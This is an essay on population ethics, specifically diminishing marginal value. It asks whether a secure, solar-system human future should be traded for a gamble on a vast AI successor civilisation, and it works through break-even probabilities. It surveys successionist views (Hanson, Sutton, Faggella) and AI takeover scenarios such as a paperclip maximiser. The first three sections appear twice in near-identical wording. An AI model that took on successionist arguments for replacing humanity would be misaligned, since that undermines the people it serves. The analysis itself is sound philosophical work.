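# Diminishing value of the future as a reason for caution about AI successors

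## The choice between a secure human future and a vast AI successor

An AI successor civilisation is a hypothetical society of artificial minds that takes humanity's place. Part of its attraction is size, because machines could live where people cannot, and so it might hold vastly more lives, and vastly more good, than a human civilisation ever would. One reply is that extra good counts for less and less once a future contains a great deal of it. If so, a modest human future that is likely to last can be worth more than a chance of something enormous. A person can think this without disliking machines or having any special fear of risk.

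The first option is a secure human future (S), a good, human-led society of limited size. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a similar society, which they call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all very happy and free to live more or less as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer little. The society fits inside the solar system.

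The alternative is a handover to AI systems, which could end in several ways that whoever permits it cannot choose between. If it goes well, the result is L, a very large successor civilisation full of good lives. It could also produce nothing of value, as in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Should The Future Be Human?*, where a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, kills everyone and converts the rest of the galaxy into paperclips. It is not conscious, makes no art, and does no science except what improves paperclip production. The handover could also lead to D, a future worse than extinction, such as an immense population of digital minds whose lives consist mostly of suffering.

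### Who welcomes succession, and who does not

The economist Robin Hanson has defended AI successors for years. His Overcoming Bias post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* starts from the premise that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulge their descendants, even very different ones. Hanson argues that future AIs are literally our descendants, because in the general theory of Darwinian selection a descendant is any later thing that an earlier thing brings about and that shares its tendencies. DNA is one way of passing on tendencies, but he says humans have evolved mostly through culture for hundreds of thousands of years, and AIs are now inheriting that culture about as fully as they can.

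Readers replied to the post that a definition cannot tell anyone what to care about. People love their children because of instinct and tradition, and that love does not extend to software just because one word covers both. The reply seems right to me as far as it goes.

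## The choice between a secure human future and a vast AI successor

An AI successor civilisation is a hypothetical society of artificial minds that replaces humanity. Part of its appeal is that machines could live where people cannot, so their civilisation might contain vastly more lives, and vastly more good, than a human one ever would. One reply is that extra good counts for less and less once a future already contains a great deal of it. If so, a modest human future that is likely to last can be worth more than a chance of a vast AI one, and a person can think this without disliking machines or being unusually afraid of risk.

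One option is a secure human future (S), a good, human-led society of limited size that is likely to last. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a similar society, which they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all of them very happy and free to live more or less as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer little. It all fits within the solar system.

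The alternative is a handover to AI systems, which could have several outcomes that whoever permits it cannot choose between. If it goes well, the result is L, a very large successor civilisation full of good lives. It could also produce nothing of value. Scott Alexander describes such an outcome in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, where a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, kills everyone and converts the rest of the galaxy into paperclips. It is not conscious, makes no art, and does only the science that improves its paperclip technology. The handover could also lead to D, a future worse than extinction, such as an immense population of digital minds whose lives consist mostly of suffering.

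### Who welcomes succession, and who does not

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson makes a case for AI successors. He starts from the premise that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. Hanson argues that future AIs are literally humanity's descendants, because in the general theory of Darwinian selection a descendant is any later thing that an earlier thing brings about and that shares its tendencies. DNA is one way to pass on tendencies, but he says humans have long evolved mostly through culture, and AIs are now inheriting as much of that culture as they can.

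Readers replied beneath the post that a definition cannot settle what people should care about. They argued that people love their children because of instinct and tradition, and that this love does not extend to software just because one word covers both. This limited point seems right. Hanson's definition shows that indulging AIs would be a familiar sort of attitude, but showing that the attitude is good takes a further argument.

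Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay in which Richard Sutton, a machine learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, compared AIs to children and said he saw nothing sacred in human DNA. Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, speaks of a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him describing it as an entity with more capability and intelligence than all of humanity, a better ability to survive, and therefore more moral value.

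In 2026 much of the debate centred on the image of the bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Elon Musk had said in 2014 that he hoped humanity was not one. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, found some wonder in the idea and remarked that people have always been bootloaders for other people, as the immigrants who came through Ellis Island were. On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote that carrying superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduces the post and notes that many took it as a call to replace the species. Musk did not write that humanity should be replaced, and according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) he still has concerns about AI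 safety.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes a milder position in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that people should survive but pass most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect. This handover would happen only once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested.

Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, rejects even this. She asks what democracy could mean in such a world and at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. She reports that outright successionism does not seem common, though she has overheard people in San Francisco say that everyone could disappear if something better took our place. Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects both to people who would let autonomous machines displace humanity and to those who would become digital posthumans and let the biological species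 die out. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in May 2026 that his company wants to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with his 2017 post, in which he described merging with machines as humanity's best chance of surviving them.

Most of these objections would still apply even if success were certain. Someone who cares about human self-determination, as Teslo does, objects to L itself. Someone who makes the argument from diminishing value can grant that an artificial life may be as good as a human one, count both in the same units, and object only that the gamble risks too much. People with no loyalty to the species can therefore accept the argument, and they would accept the handover if the odds were good enough.

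### Putting a value on a future

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and by how much. Moorhouse and MacAskill define "how much" using gambles. On a scale where extinction has a value of zero, a superb future is more than twice as good as a modest one exactly when a 50% chance of the superb future and a 50% chance of extinction is better than a certainty of the modest one.

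The expected value of a gamble is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A risk-neutral chooser ranks options by expected value alone.

How much value a future has depends on the axiology. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it, so value increases linearly with the number of equally good lives.

An everyday choice illustrates the alternative. A walker setting out on a hot day can take two litres of water for certain, or toss a coin for twenty litres or none. The toss gives ten litres on average, five times the certain amount. But suppose two litres would give her 90 per cent of the benefit that any amount of water could give her today, and twenty litres would give her 99 per cent. The toss then has an expected value of 49.5 per cent, against 90 per cent for the two litres, so she maximises expected value by taking the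 two litres.

For this walker the value of water is concave, meaning that each further litre adds less than the one before. It is also bounded, since no amount, even a lake, is worth more than 100 to her. Value can be concave without being bounded, because each gain can be smaller than the last while the total still grows without limit. The argument about AI successors requires value to have a ceiling, or at least to level off enough to behave as if it had one over the sizes in question.

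The water example may not apply to happy lives. Extra water becomes less valuable because the walker has a fixed need for it, but the value of a happy life does not obviously depend on meeting a need. The ten-billionth happy person enjoys being alive as much as the first, so defenders of the total view can fairly ask why that person should count for less because of how many others there are.

### Why the total view favours the gamble

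Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the affectable universe, the part a civilisation from Earth could ever influence, contains 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society spread across the entire Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, assuming nobody else would put the other galaxies to excellent use.

Suppose that S is that galaxy-wide society, which is a generous assumption for the human side, and that L would fill all 20 billion galaxies to the same standard. The break-even probability, p*, is the chance of success at which the gamble is as good as S, which here is one in 20 billion. A handover with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and no value if it failed, would be 20,000 times as good as a flourishing galaxy for certain.

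The gap widens when S is a common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a linear view, the gamble is vastly better.

Counting lives gives the same result. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper on why effects on the far future matter most, use Toby Newberry's estimates of how many lives could follow ours:

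| Where civilisation lives | Future lives, biological | Future lives, digital |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

Including digital minds raises estimates of how much conscious life the future could contain, because they could live in more kinds of environment and produce more conscious life from the same energy. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones, so their reasoning also covers a successor civilisation.

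A high chance of failure hardly matters on this way of counting. A 50 per cent chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number of future people. But if we start with a future of 10 billion people per century for a million years, adding a 1 per cent chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years raises the expected number about a hundredfold. The expected total therefore depends mostly on the largest scenario that anyone takes seriously.

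These figures are guesses, and the authors present them as indications of magnitude. But doubting them does little to support caution. If the largest estimate were cut by a factor of a million, it would still be 10³⁹, a trillion times the biggest future available to a biological Solar System. Someone who takes a linear view and rejects the gamble has to claim that the chance of a good successor civilisation is practically nil, and few people are in a position to know that.

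### The argument in premises

The other way to resist is to deny that value is linear. Write v for the value function, the rule that gives the value v(x) of a future containing x units of good. Write k for its scale, the amount of good around which a bounded v starts to level off. Several formulas for v have this shape, and they flatten at different speeds. With S and L standing for the amounts of good in the two futures, the argument runs:

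1. Value levels off. Beyond an amount somewhere around k, more good adds little, and no amount pushes value past a ceiling.
2. S is already high on the curve. A secure human future contains enough good that v(S) is close to v(L).
3. The gamble on L has a real chance of failure.

Therefore S has the higher expected value, and a risk-neutral chooser should keep it.

Choosing S gives up a fraction of L's value for certain, while the gamble risks losing all of it. If failure leaves nothing of value, S is better exactly when the fraction given up is smaller than the probability of failure. If v(S) is 95 per cent of v(L), a handover with a 10 per cent chance of failing is a mistake, but one with a 3 per cent chance is worth making. The break-even probability of success, p*, is therefore 0.95, compared with one in 20 billion on the total view. The difference comes entirely from the shape of v.

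Each later step tests one of the three premises or the inference from them. The most contested premise is that value levels off. Its defenders must explain why each additional life, and not just each additional unit of something useful like water, should count for less as the total grows. They must also accept that anyone close enough to the ceiling will turn down arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny extra risk. A person who is unsure whether value is bounded or linear also needs a way to act on both possibilities at once.

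The claim that S is high on the curve depends on k and on B, the background value of whatever exists regardless of our choice, including past lives and any distant civilisations. If v applies to the universe as a whole and B is very large, then even L is a small addition to it, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that such a bounded view is linear in practice, which makes the gamble worth taking again at almost the same odds as before. Applying v only to the difference humanity makes would avoid this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think that view has major problems of its own. This is probably the most serious objection to the argument, because it can succeed even if value is bounded.

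The possibility of D makes the gamble look worse. It may also count against S, because a human-led society can go terribly wrong too, and the definition of "secure" has to state how likely that is.

The inference raises two further questions. One is whether the caution comes from how good the outcomes are or from an ordinary dislike of risk built into v. The other is whether S and L are the only options, since a society that keeps S for a few centuries may still be able to choose L later, when it knows more about what L would bring.

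## Choosing what has diminishing value and how fast

To apply the premise that value levels off, a person has to decide what x measures and how quickly v flattens. The candidates for x are the number of lives, the total welfare in them, how long a civilisation lasts, the resources it uses, and the quality of each life. These mostly rise together among human societies, since a country with more people and resources usually contains more welfare, but they can vary independently among possible AI successors.

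The table compares three invented futures. In the human one, a trillion people live over its whole history, each with a lifetime welfare of 100, where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The successor crowd has 10¹⁸ digital minds, a million times as many, also with a welfare of 100 each. The successor elite has only a billion members, but each has a welfare of ten million, far beyond anything a human brain can feel. The table gives the value of each successor future as a multiple of the human one, using the curve x/(x + k). Here x is the number of lives, total welfare, or welfare per life, and k is ten billion lives, a trillion units of welfare, or a welfare of 10 per life, respectively.

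| What levels off | Successor crowd | Successor elite |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (total view) | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Number of lives | 1.01 | about 9,200 |
| Total welfare | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Quality of each life | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

If value levels off only as the number of beings grows, the crowd carries little weight, but it can still seem worth risking the human future for a one-in-9,000 chance of the elite. If value levels off only as quality of life rises, the elite carries little weight and the crowd can seem worth the gamble. Having value level off as total welfare grows avoids both problems.

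Resources are a means to the other things that might have diminishing value, such as lives and duration. A claim that additional resources add less and less value usually combines a moral claim about lives with an engineering claim about how many good lives a star can support, and better technology could make the engineering claim false. Duration matters mostly to people who care about humanity's survival, and measuring value by it raises separate problems.

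### The Repugnant Conclusion

Much of the philosophical work on diminishing value began as a response to a problem for the total view, which Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984. Spears and Stefánsson (2021) describe it in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*. For any number of people with equally excellent lives, some other population would be better even though nobody in it has a life that is more than barely worth living. The total view implies this because it ranks populations by their total welfare. Ten billion people at a welfare of 100 have a total of one trillion, so slightly more than ten trillion people at 0.1 have a higher total.

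Ranking populations by average welfare avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but has implausible implications in other cases. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, borrows a case from Parfit in which Adam and Eve, both at welfare 100, could create a hundred people at 99. This would lower the average, so the average view implies that it would be wrong, which is hard to believe when there are only two people in the world.

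In *Value and population size* (1983), Thomas Hurka proposed, as a compromise, principles on which an increase in population has more value when the population is small than when it is large. He supported them partly by pointing out that people will go to great lengths to save the last few members of an endangered species simply because there are few of them. One of his principles uses a graph with a curve for each level of average welfare. Each curve rises with population size and then flattens. A world's value is the height, at its population size, of the curve for its average welfare.

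Yew-Kwang Ng's Theory X′ turns the idea into a formula. Write N for the number of people who ever live and q for their average lifetime welfare. Then

value = q × f(N),

where f is a function that dampens numbers. In the version that Greaves, in *Population axiology*, discusses, f always rises, always bends downwards and never passes a ceiling. When N is small, f is close to a straight line, so the formula gives roughly the total. When N is large, f barely changes, so the formula gives roughly the average. If the ceiling of f is 1, no number of people at 0.1 can be worth more than 0.1, while ten billion people at 100 may already be worth nearly 100.

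Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, note that a principle of Ng's type avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if and only if f is bounded. It is not enough for f to rise more and more slowly. Suppose f(N) is the square root of N, which slows but has no upper limit. Ten billion people with an average wellbeing of 100 then score 10 million, and so do ten quadrillion people with an average of 0.1. Any larger population at 0.1 scores higher, so the Repugnant Conclusion returns.

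Ng himself did not adopt Theory X′. Ng (1989), in *What should we do about future generations?*, shows that two principles that look harmless together lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. The Mere Addition Principle holds that adding people with lives worth living never makes things worse if no one else is affected. Non-Antiegalitarianism holds that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower total welfare. By the first principle, adding 999 billion people with a welfare of 0.1 to a billion people at 100 makes things no worse. By the second, a trillion people at 0.2 are better than this mixed population, because they are all equal and their total is slightly higher. A trillion drab lives are therefore better than a billion excellent ones, even though neither principle assumes the total view. Ng concludes that impartial comparisons should use the total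 view, though he allows people to favour their own interests where those are at stake.

### Hudson's hermit and Sider's reply

James Hudson used mere addition to attack all compromise theories. Suppose I create a hermit whose life is worth living and who never meets anyone, and I had nothing better to do with my time. On the average view, whether this was right depends on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how well they lived. The hermit lowers the average if a great many of them lived splendidly, and raises it if they were miserable. Hudson found it absurd that the Egyptians should matter. Compromise theories behave like the average view when populations are large, so he thought the case refuted all of them.

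Sider showed that it does not. He ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off and gives each a little less weight than the one before:

value = u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …,

where u₁ is the highest welfare and r is a number slightly above 1. A separate sum handles lives with negative welfare, starting from the worst. If everyone has the same welfare u, the value can never exceed u × r/(r − 1). With r at 1.01, that ceiling is worth 101 full-weight lives. For it to be worth a trillion, r can exceed 1 by only about a trillionth.

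On this theory, adding the hermit always makes the world better. When he joins the ranking, everyone below him moves down one place. Each existing place then holds a life at least as good as before, and a new place at the bottom holds an extra positive life.

Sider's formula has strange implications for equality. Greaves gives the example of Jim at welfare 100 and Bob at 20. Taking 40 from Jim and giving it to Bob leaves both at 60, yet the formula counts this as a loss because the 40 units had more weight in Jim's place than in Bob's. The formula would also put a successor elite at the top of the ranking and push human lives down into the discounted places. Sider did not recommend his theory, and he conceded that the Egyptians still matter in a case with two hermits, where they would affect how much one hermit's welfare counts against the other's.

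Theories closer to Hurka's and Ng's have a different drawback. Bossert and colleagues prove that, under a fairly mild condition about large populations, any theory in a broad class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion, which says that it is sometimes better to add people whose lives are bad than people whose lives are good. For example, suppose a thousand people each have a welfare of 100. Adding one person at −100 lowers the average to 99.8, while adding a thousand people at 50 lowers it to 75, so the average view implies that adding the one bad life is better. A dampened theory has the same implication once f has flattened.

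Spears and Stefánsson ask how fast value can diminish in such theories without absurd results in the actual world. They start from the modest demand that adding a contented professor from a rich country should not make the history of the world worse. They also suppose that humanity's future will be long and that people will on average be three times as well off as the professor. If f(N) is N raised to a power between 0 and 1, the power must then be at least 0.67, or the fall in the average outweighs the professor's own welfare. With a power of 0.67, about 32 million people with welfare 0.1 are better than a thousand people with welfare 100. To avoid such trades, f must flatten, but if it had already flattened, adding the professor would make the world's history worse. I doubt many people who like the idea of dampened numbers would accept that.

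### Simple formulas for v

Applying v directly to total welfare avoids the problem with the hermit. Each added life worth living raises the total, so it counts as an improvement, however slight, as long as v keeps rising with the total.

For the same reason, this approach does not escape the Repugnant Conclusion. If v always rises, it ranks outcomes exactly as the total view does. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, explains that utilitarians with and without a cap agree about which of two certain outcomes is better, but differ when there is risk. So although the Repugnant Conclusion is the most famous reason for believing in diminishing value, it gives little support to caution about L. It is a reason to deny that a large number of lives can make up for their poor quality, and the lives in L are excellent.

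The justification for v has to come from elsewhere, but the shape of v is easy to write down. The table shows how the values of five functions change as x grows, with x measured in multiples of k. These functions cover the range that matters.

| x | Linear: x/k | Square root: √(x/k) | Logarithm: ln(1 + x/k) | x/(x + k) | 1 − e^(−x/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10k | 10 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.91 | 0.99995 |
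| 100k | 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1,000,000k | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 | 0.999999 | 1, for any purpose |

The square root and the logarithm are concave but unbounded, while the last two functions are concave and bounded, with a ceiling of 1. The function x²/(x² + k²) is bounded but not concave throughout. It curves upwards at first, so someone with a small future would be eager to gamble on a larger one.

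The scale k has a slightly different meaning in each bounded function. In x/(x + k), it is the amount of good at which a future's value reaches half the ceiling. In 1 − e^(−x/k), it is the amount at which the value reaches 63 per cent of the ceiling. For amounts of good well below k, both functions are nearly linear, so they behave like the total view. Changing k in the square root function doesn't affect any comparison between gambles, because it multiplies every value by the same number.

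How fast a bounded function approaches its ceiling also matters, because a gamble can add at most the remaining gap. At x = 100k, x/(x + k) is still about 1 per cent below its ceiling, while the exponential has practically reached it.

Beckstead describes another possibility, in which the value of each additional good period of history falls for a while and then settles at a fixed share of the value of the first. A share of 10 per cent would barely weaken his case for the overwhelming importance of the far future, and it would not do much to support caution either. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimate of 20 billion galaxies, if each one after the first were worth a tenth as much, filling them all would still be worth two billion times as much as filling one. The case for caution about L requires the extra value to fall close to zero, and to do so early by cosmic standards.

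### Whether a solar system is nearly enough

The most direct reason to believe in an early ceiling on value is a judgement about common-sense utopia, a peaceful society of a hundred billion people within the solar system. Few people who hear it described think it misses nearly everything worth having because the other galaxies are empty, as it would if value rose in proportion to size.

Anyone who adopts a ceiling for this reason has to put it low. Suppose a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people has 95 per cent of the value of any future, however large. With x/(x + k), k is then the good in an equally happy and equally lasting society of about 5 billion people, and such a society of 8 billion would already have 60 per cent of all possible value. With the exponential, k corresponds to 33 billion people, and the society of 8 billion has only 21 per cent. The functions differ mainly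 in how much value they give to small futures, so the choice between them depends on whether growing from 8 billion happy people to a hundred billion would be a modest gain or a very large one.

Beckstead tests the idea of a ceiling by adding time instead of space. In the Last Colony, civilisation has lasted a billion years, the Sun is about to end life on Earth, and people can settle one more planet that will support them for another billion years. In the Very Last Colony, civilisation has lasted 100 trillion years and people have the same chance to add a final billion. Most people feel that settling the planet matters much more in the first case, as a ceiling would imply.

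But a ceiling implies more than the intuition supports. If civilisation reaches the ceiling within 100 trillion years, the last billion years of happy lives are worth practically nothing, and so is a discovery that people could flourish for another 10⁸⁰ years. If civilisation has not reached the ceiling by then, Beckstead argues, the ceiling is unlikely to affect any decision we make now. Someone who places the ceiling near a solar-system society is committed to the verdict that Beckstead finds hardest to accept.

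One response is to measure a future's value relative to its potential, so that the ceiling rises when more is possible. Beckstead objects that this makes the value of a history depend on options nobody took. Suppose one civilisation lasts 100 trillion years after turning down an extra billion, and another takes the extra billion but turns down 10⁸⁰ years more. Measured by potential, the second history is worse, even though it contains everything in the first plus a billion more good years.

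He also thinks the Very Last Colony seems unimportant because people tend to focus on proportions, even when the absolute amounts are the same. The Last Colony doubles the length of civilisation, while the Very Last Colony extends it by a hundred-thousandth. He cites a 1997 experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues in which participants chose between two programmes that would each supply clean water and save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. They significantly preferred the programme in the smaller camp. In a study by Paul Slovic ten years later, people were also willing to pay significantly more for a programme like that one.

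People may also be unable to grasp very large numbers. The introductory article *Population Ethics* includes among the replies to the Repugnant Conclusion the claim that human brains struggle to see how a great many small values add up to a large one.

These explanations carry some weight, but the refugee experiment does not settle the matter. Choosing the smaller camp is clearly an error, because each refugee has the same life to lose whatever the size of the camp. But the two sides dispute whether an extra happy person adds as much value in a huge population as in a small one. Beckstead himself says more tests are needed to show that proportional thinking causes the judgement about the colonies.

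### Survival as the thing that matters

Some people care above all that humanity continues, and much less about how large it becomes. Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), argues that humanity has value in its own right, which gives us a reason to keep it going but not to add to its numbers. Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), imagines learning that the world will end thirty days after one's own death, and argues that much of what we now do would then seem pointless. On views like these, ensuring humanity's survival secures most of the value.

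Grill (2015) asks how the value of humanity's survival could fit into a theory of value. He notes that nearly everyone who writes about the value of populations ignores how those populations are spread over time. The exception he names is Hurka, whose article opens with the value that Leibniz, Kant and Aquinas placed on preserving animal species.

Beckstead raises a problem for measuring survival by how long civilisation lasts. Suppose people could settle either a nearby planet now, while Earth is still inhabited, or a distant one that colonists would reach after a billion years in stasis, once Earth was dead. The same number of people would live either way, but civilisation would last longer if they chose the distant planet. If duration itself were very valuable, it would be right to send colonists there even if their lives would be noticeably worse, which seems clearly wrong. He also points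 out that, under relativity, two planets far enough apart can be inhabited at the same time in one frame of reference and one after the other in another, and argues that the value of an outcome should not depend on the choice of frame.

A defender of survival can answer that what matters is the continuation of culture, projects and institutions, and that elapsed time is only a rough guide to it. Even so, Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, raises a worry about Jeff McMahan's judgement that extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. If McMahan is right, survival would seem to be better even in many cases where it makes things worse in other respects.

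If humanity's survival is valuable in itself, S contains something that L lacks. Like Teslo's concern for self-determination, this may be a good reason to refuse L, but it is separate from diminishing value.

### Variety and its limits

Digital minds make it more pressing to decide whether variety matters, because anyone who can run one mind could, with enough computing power, run a trillion identical copies. Many people who think a second happy person is as good as the first will hesitate to say the same of the trillionth copy of one happy day. If what matters is the range of good lives, value levels off once a civilisation has lived most of the kinds worth living, because later lives mostly repeat earlier ones.

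Larry Temkin's capped model has a similar structure. He compares judging an outcome with judging a gymnast, who can score at most 10 in each event, so an excellent beam routine cannot make up for a failure on the bars. If welfare, knowledge, justice and other values each have a maximum score, a good society confined to the solar system might score near the maximum on all of them. However, Temkin rejects using such caps to limit the value of further generations.

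Variety gives us good reason to put little value on copies, but it supports caution less than it first seems to. The range of possible minds may be vastly larger than the range of human ones, and a successor civilisation could explore far more of it than people could, so S might be low on the curve when measured in variety. Beckstead considers a version in which doubling a single closely connected society adds little but founding a separate one adds a great deal. That would also favour L, whose billions of galaxies are too far apart to share a culture.

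### What surveys show

*Population ethical intuitions* (2022), by Lucius Caviola, David Althaus, Andreas Mogensen and Geoffrey Goodwin, reports nine experiments on how ordinary people make these judgements. In some, participants required more happy people than unhappy ones to judge a population good on the whole. In others, they rated adding happy people as good and adding unhappy people as bad. That is some evidence against the idea that adding lives is neither good nor bad.

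When participants compared whole populations, they preferred both higher total welfare and higher average welfare. Because they cared about the average, some preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world, provided the newcomers suffered slightly less than those already there. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, they favoured the higher total more strongly. So people start out with something like the mixed attitude that Hurka and Ng tried to formalise, and reflection moves them towards the total view.

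This is stronger evidence against dampening numbers than against a bounded v. A person who applies a bounded v to total welfare ranks populations just as the total view does, so researchers couldn't distinguish the two by asking only which of two populations is better. To find out whether people think value levels off, researchers would have to offer them gambles, then separate any caution due to the value of the outcomes from caution due to a dislike of risk.

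## Calculating when the gamble should be refused

Let p be the probability that a handover to AI succeeds and brings about L. For now, assume that failure means extinction, and give extinction a value of 0. The expected value of the gamble is then

p × v(L) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × v(L).

Keeping a secure S has a value of v(S). The two options are equally good when p × v(L) = v(S), so the break-even probability is

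p* = v(S) / v(L).

If failure could also lead to a future worse than extinction, the gamble needs better odds than this.

Let S be 1 unit of good and L be 20 billion, to match Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimate of the number of galaxies within reach. The value functions then give these thresholds:

| Value function | Scale | p* |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | any | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ (1 in 20 billion) |
| Square root | any | 7 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 140,000) |
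| ln(1 + x/k) | k = S | 0.03 |
| ln(1 + x/k) | k = S/10,000 | 0.28 |
| x/(x + k) | k = S | 0.50 |
| x/(x + k) | k = S/4 | 0.80 |
| 1 − e^(−x/k) | k = S | 0.63 |
| 1 − e^(−x/k) | k = S/4 | 0.98 |

Although the square root is concave, it still implies that a flourishing galaxy is worth risking for a 1-in-140,000 chance of the larger prize, L. The logarithm gives a much higher threshold, 0.28 when S is ten thousand times k, but this threshold falls toward zero as L grows. If L were 10⁴⁰ times as large as S, it would be about 0.09. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* treats views on which value grows more slowly than resources but without limit as less plausible than bounded ones.

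For the bounded functions, the size of the prize L hardly matters once it is far above k, because v(L) is then almost at its ceiling and p* is roughly the share of that ceiling that v(S) reaches. Take x/(x + k) with k = S/4. If L were twice as large as S, p* would be 0.9. Increasing L further, even infinitely, lowers p* towards 0.8 but never below it. For a person who holds this view, it therefore hardly matters whether the accessible universe has 20 billion galaxies or 20 trillion.

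### How low the ceiling has to be

Whether believing in a ceiling on value makes someone cautious depends on where the ceiling is. Suppose k is 10 billion times S, so that value only starts to level off after a civilisation has filled billions of galaxies. With x/(x + k), S then has about 10⁻¹⁰ of the maximum value and L has two thirds of it, which gives p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is three times the threshold on the linear view, but someone with this view would still gamble a whole galaxy on a chance of about 1 in 7 billion. So for any decision people will face, this bounded view is as bold as the total view.

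The next table shows how the threshold changes as k rises, with L still at 20 billion.

| k as a multiple of S | p* with x/(x + k) | p* with 1 − e^(−x/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/99 | 0.99 | practically 1 |
| 1/9 | 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 10 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Even k = S is not especially cautious. With x/(x + k), it gives S half of all possible value, so someone who holds this view should accept any gamble with better than even odds, including one with a 40 per cent chance of extinction. To refuse a handover with a 10 per cent chance of failing, she has to think that S has more than 90 per cent of the value of L. This requires S to be at least nine times k with x/(x + k), but only about 2.3 times k with the exponential.

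People who have a theoretical reason for a ceiling on value often have no reason to put it this low. Someone might adopt a ceiling only to stop infinite or absurdly large values from dominating every decision, and a ceiling far above anything humanity could achieve would do that. The argument for caution works only if S is far up the curve, and that premise has to be justified by a judgement about S itself.

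That judgement can be circular. If a person sets k by asking herself at what odds she would exchange S for a gamble on L, the formula will return those odds. She can check the judgement by using the same function on a different choice. Suppose S is a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people and she sets k at a quarter of S, which corresponds to an equally happy and lasting society of 25 billion. She will refuse to risk S for L if the chance of extinction is above 20 per cent, which seems sensible. Now suppose that she lives instead in a secure and happy society of 8 billion, and can gamble on reaching S. The smaller society has a value of 8/33, or 0.24, and S has a value of 0.8, so p* is 0.30. By her value function, she should accept a 69 per cent chance of extinction to grow from 8 billion people to a hundred billion.

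I suspect most people drawn to the argument for caution would find this appalling, but it follows from the function being nearly linear well below k. Moving S to 95 per cent of the ceiling does not help enough, since x/(x + k) still justifies a 36 per cent risk of extinction for the same step, and the exponential justifies 78 per cent. To refuse a 10 per cent risk at 8 billion people, someone using x/(x + k) has to set k at about 1 billion and accept that S has 99 per cent of all possible value. So being cautious in the present world as well as in a future utopia requires value to approach its ceiling very early, with the drawbacks that brings.

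### If the human future is also at risk

So far S has been certain. If a human-led future has only a probability r of lasting, and otherwise ends in extinction before achieving much, its expected value is r × v(S), and the threshold becomes

p* = r × v(S) / v(L).

In the earlier case, S has 95 per cent of the value of L, so p* is 0.95 when S is certain. If S has a 70 per cent chance of lasting, p* falls to 0.665. If S has a 50 per cent chance of lasting, p* falls to 0.475, so a handover with a 48 per cent chance of success is the better choice, even though it is slightly less likely to succeed than S is to last.

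When S and L have almost the same value, the decision depends on which is more likely to last, so diminishing value favours the safer option, whether humans or AIs lead it. For example, the choice might be between an AI civilisation that would stay within the solar system and have a 90 per cent chance of lasting, and a human civilisation that would spread across the galaxy and have a 60 per cent chance. If the value of both were near the ceiling, the argument from diminishing value would favour the AI civilisation, while the total view would favour the human one.

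The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that opponents of advanced AI tend to forget this side of the comparison. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that every available path is risky. He compares developing superintelligence to surgery on a patient with advanced heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly get worse without the operation.

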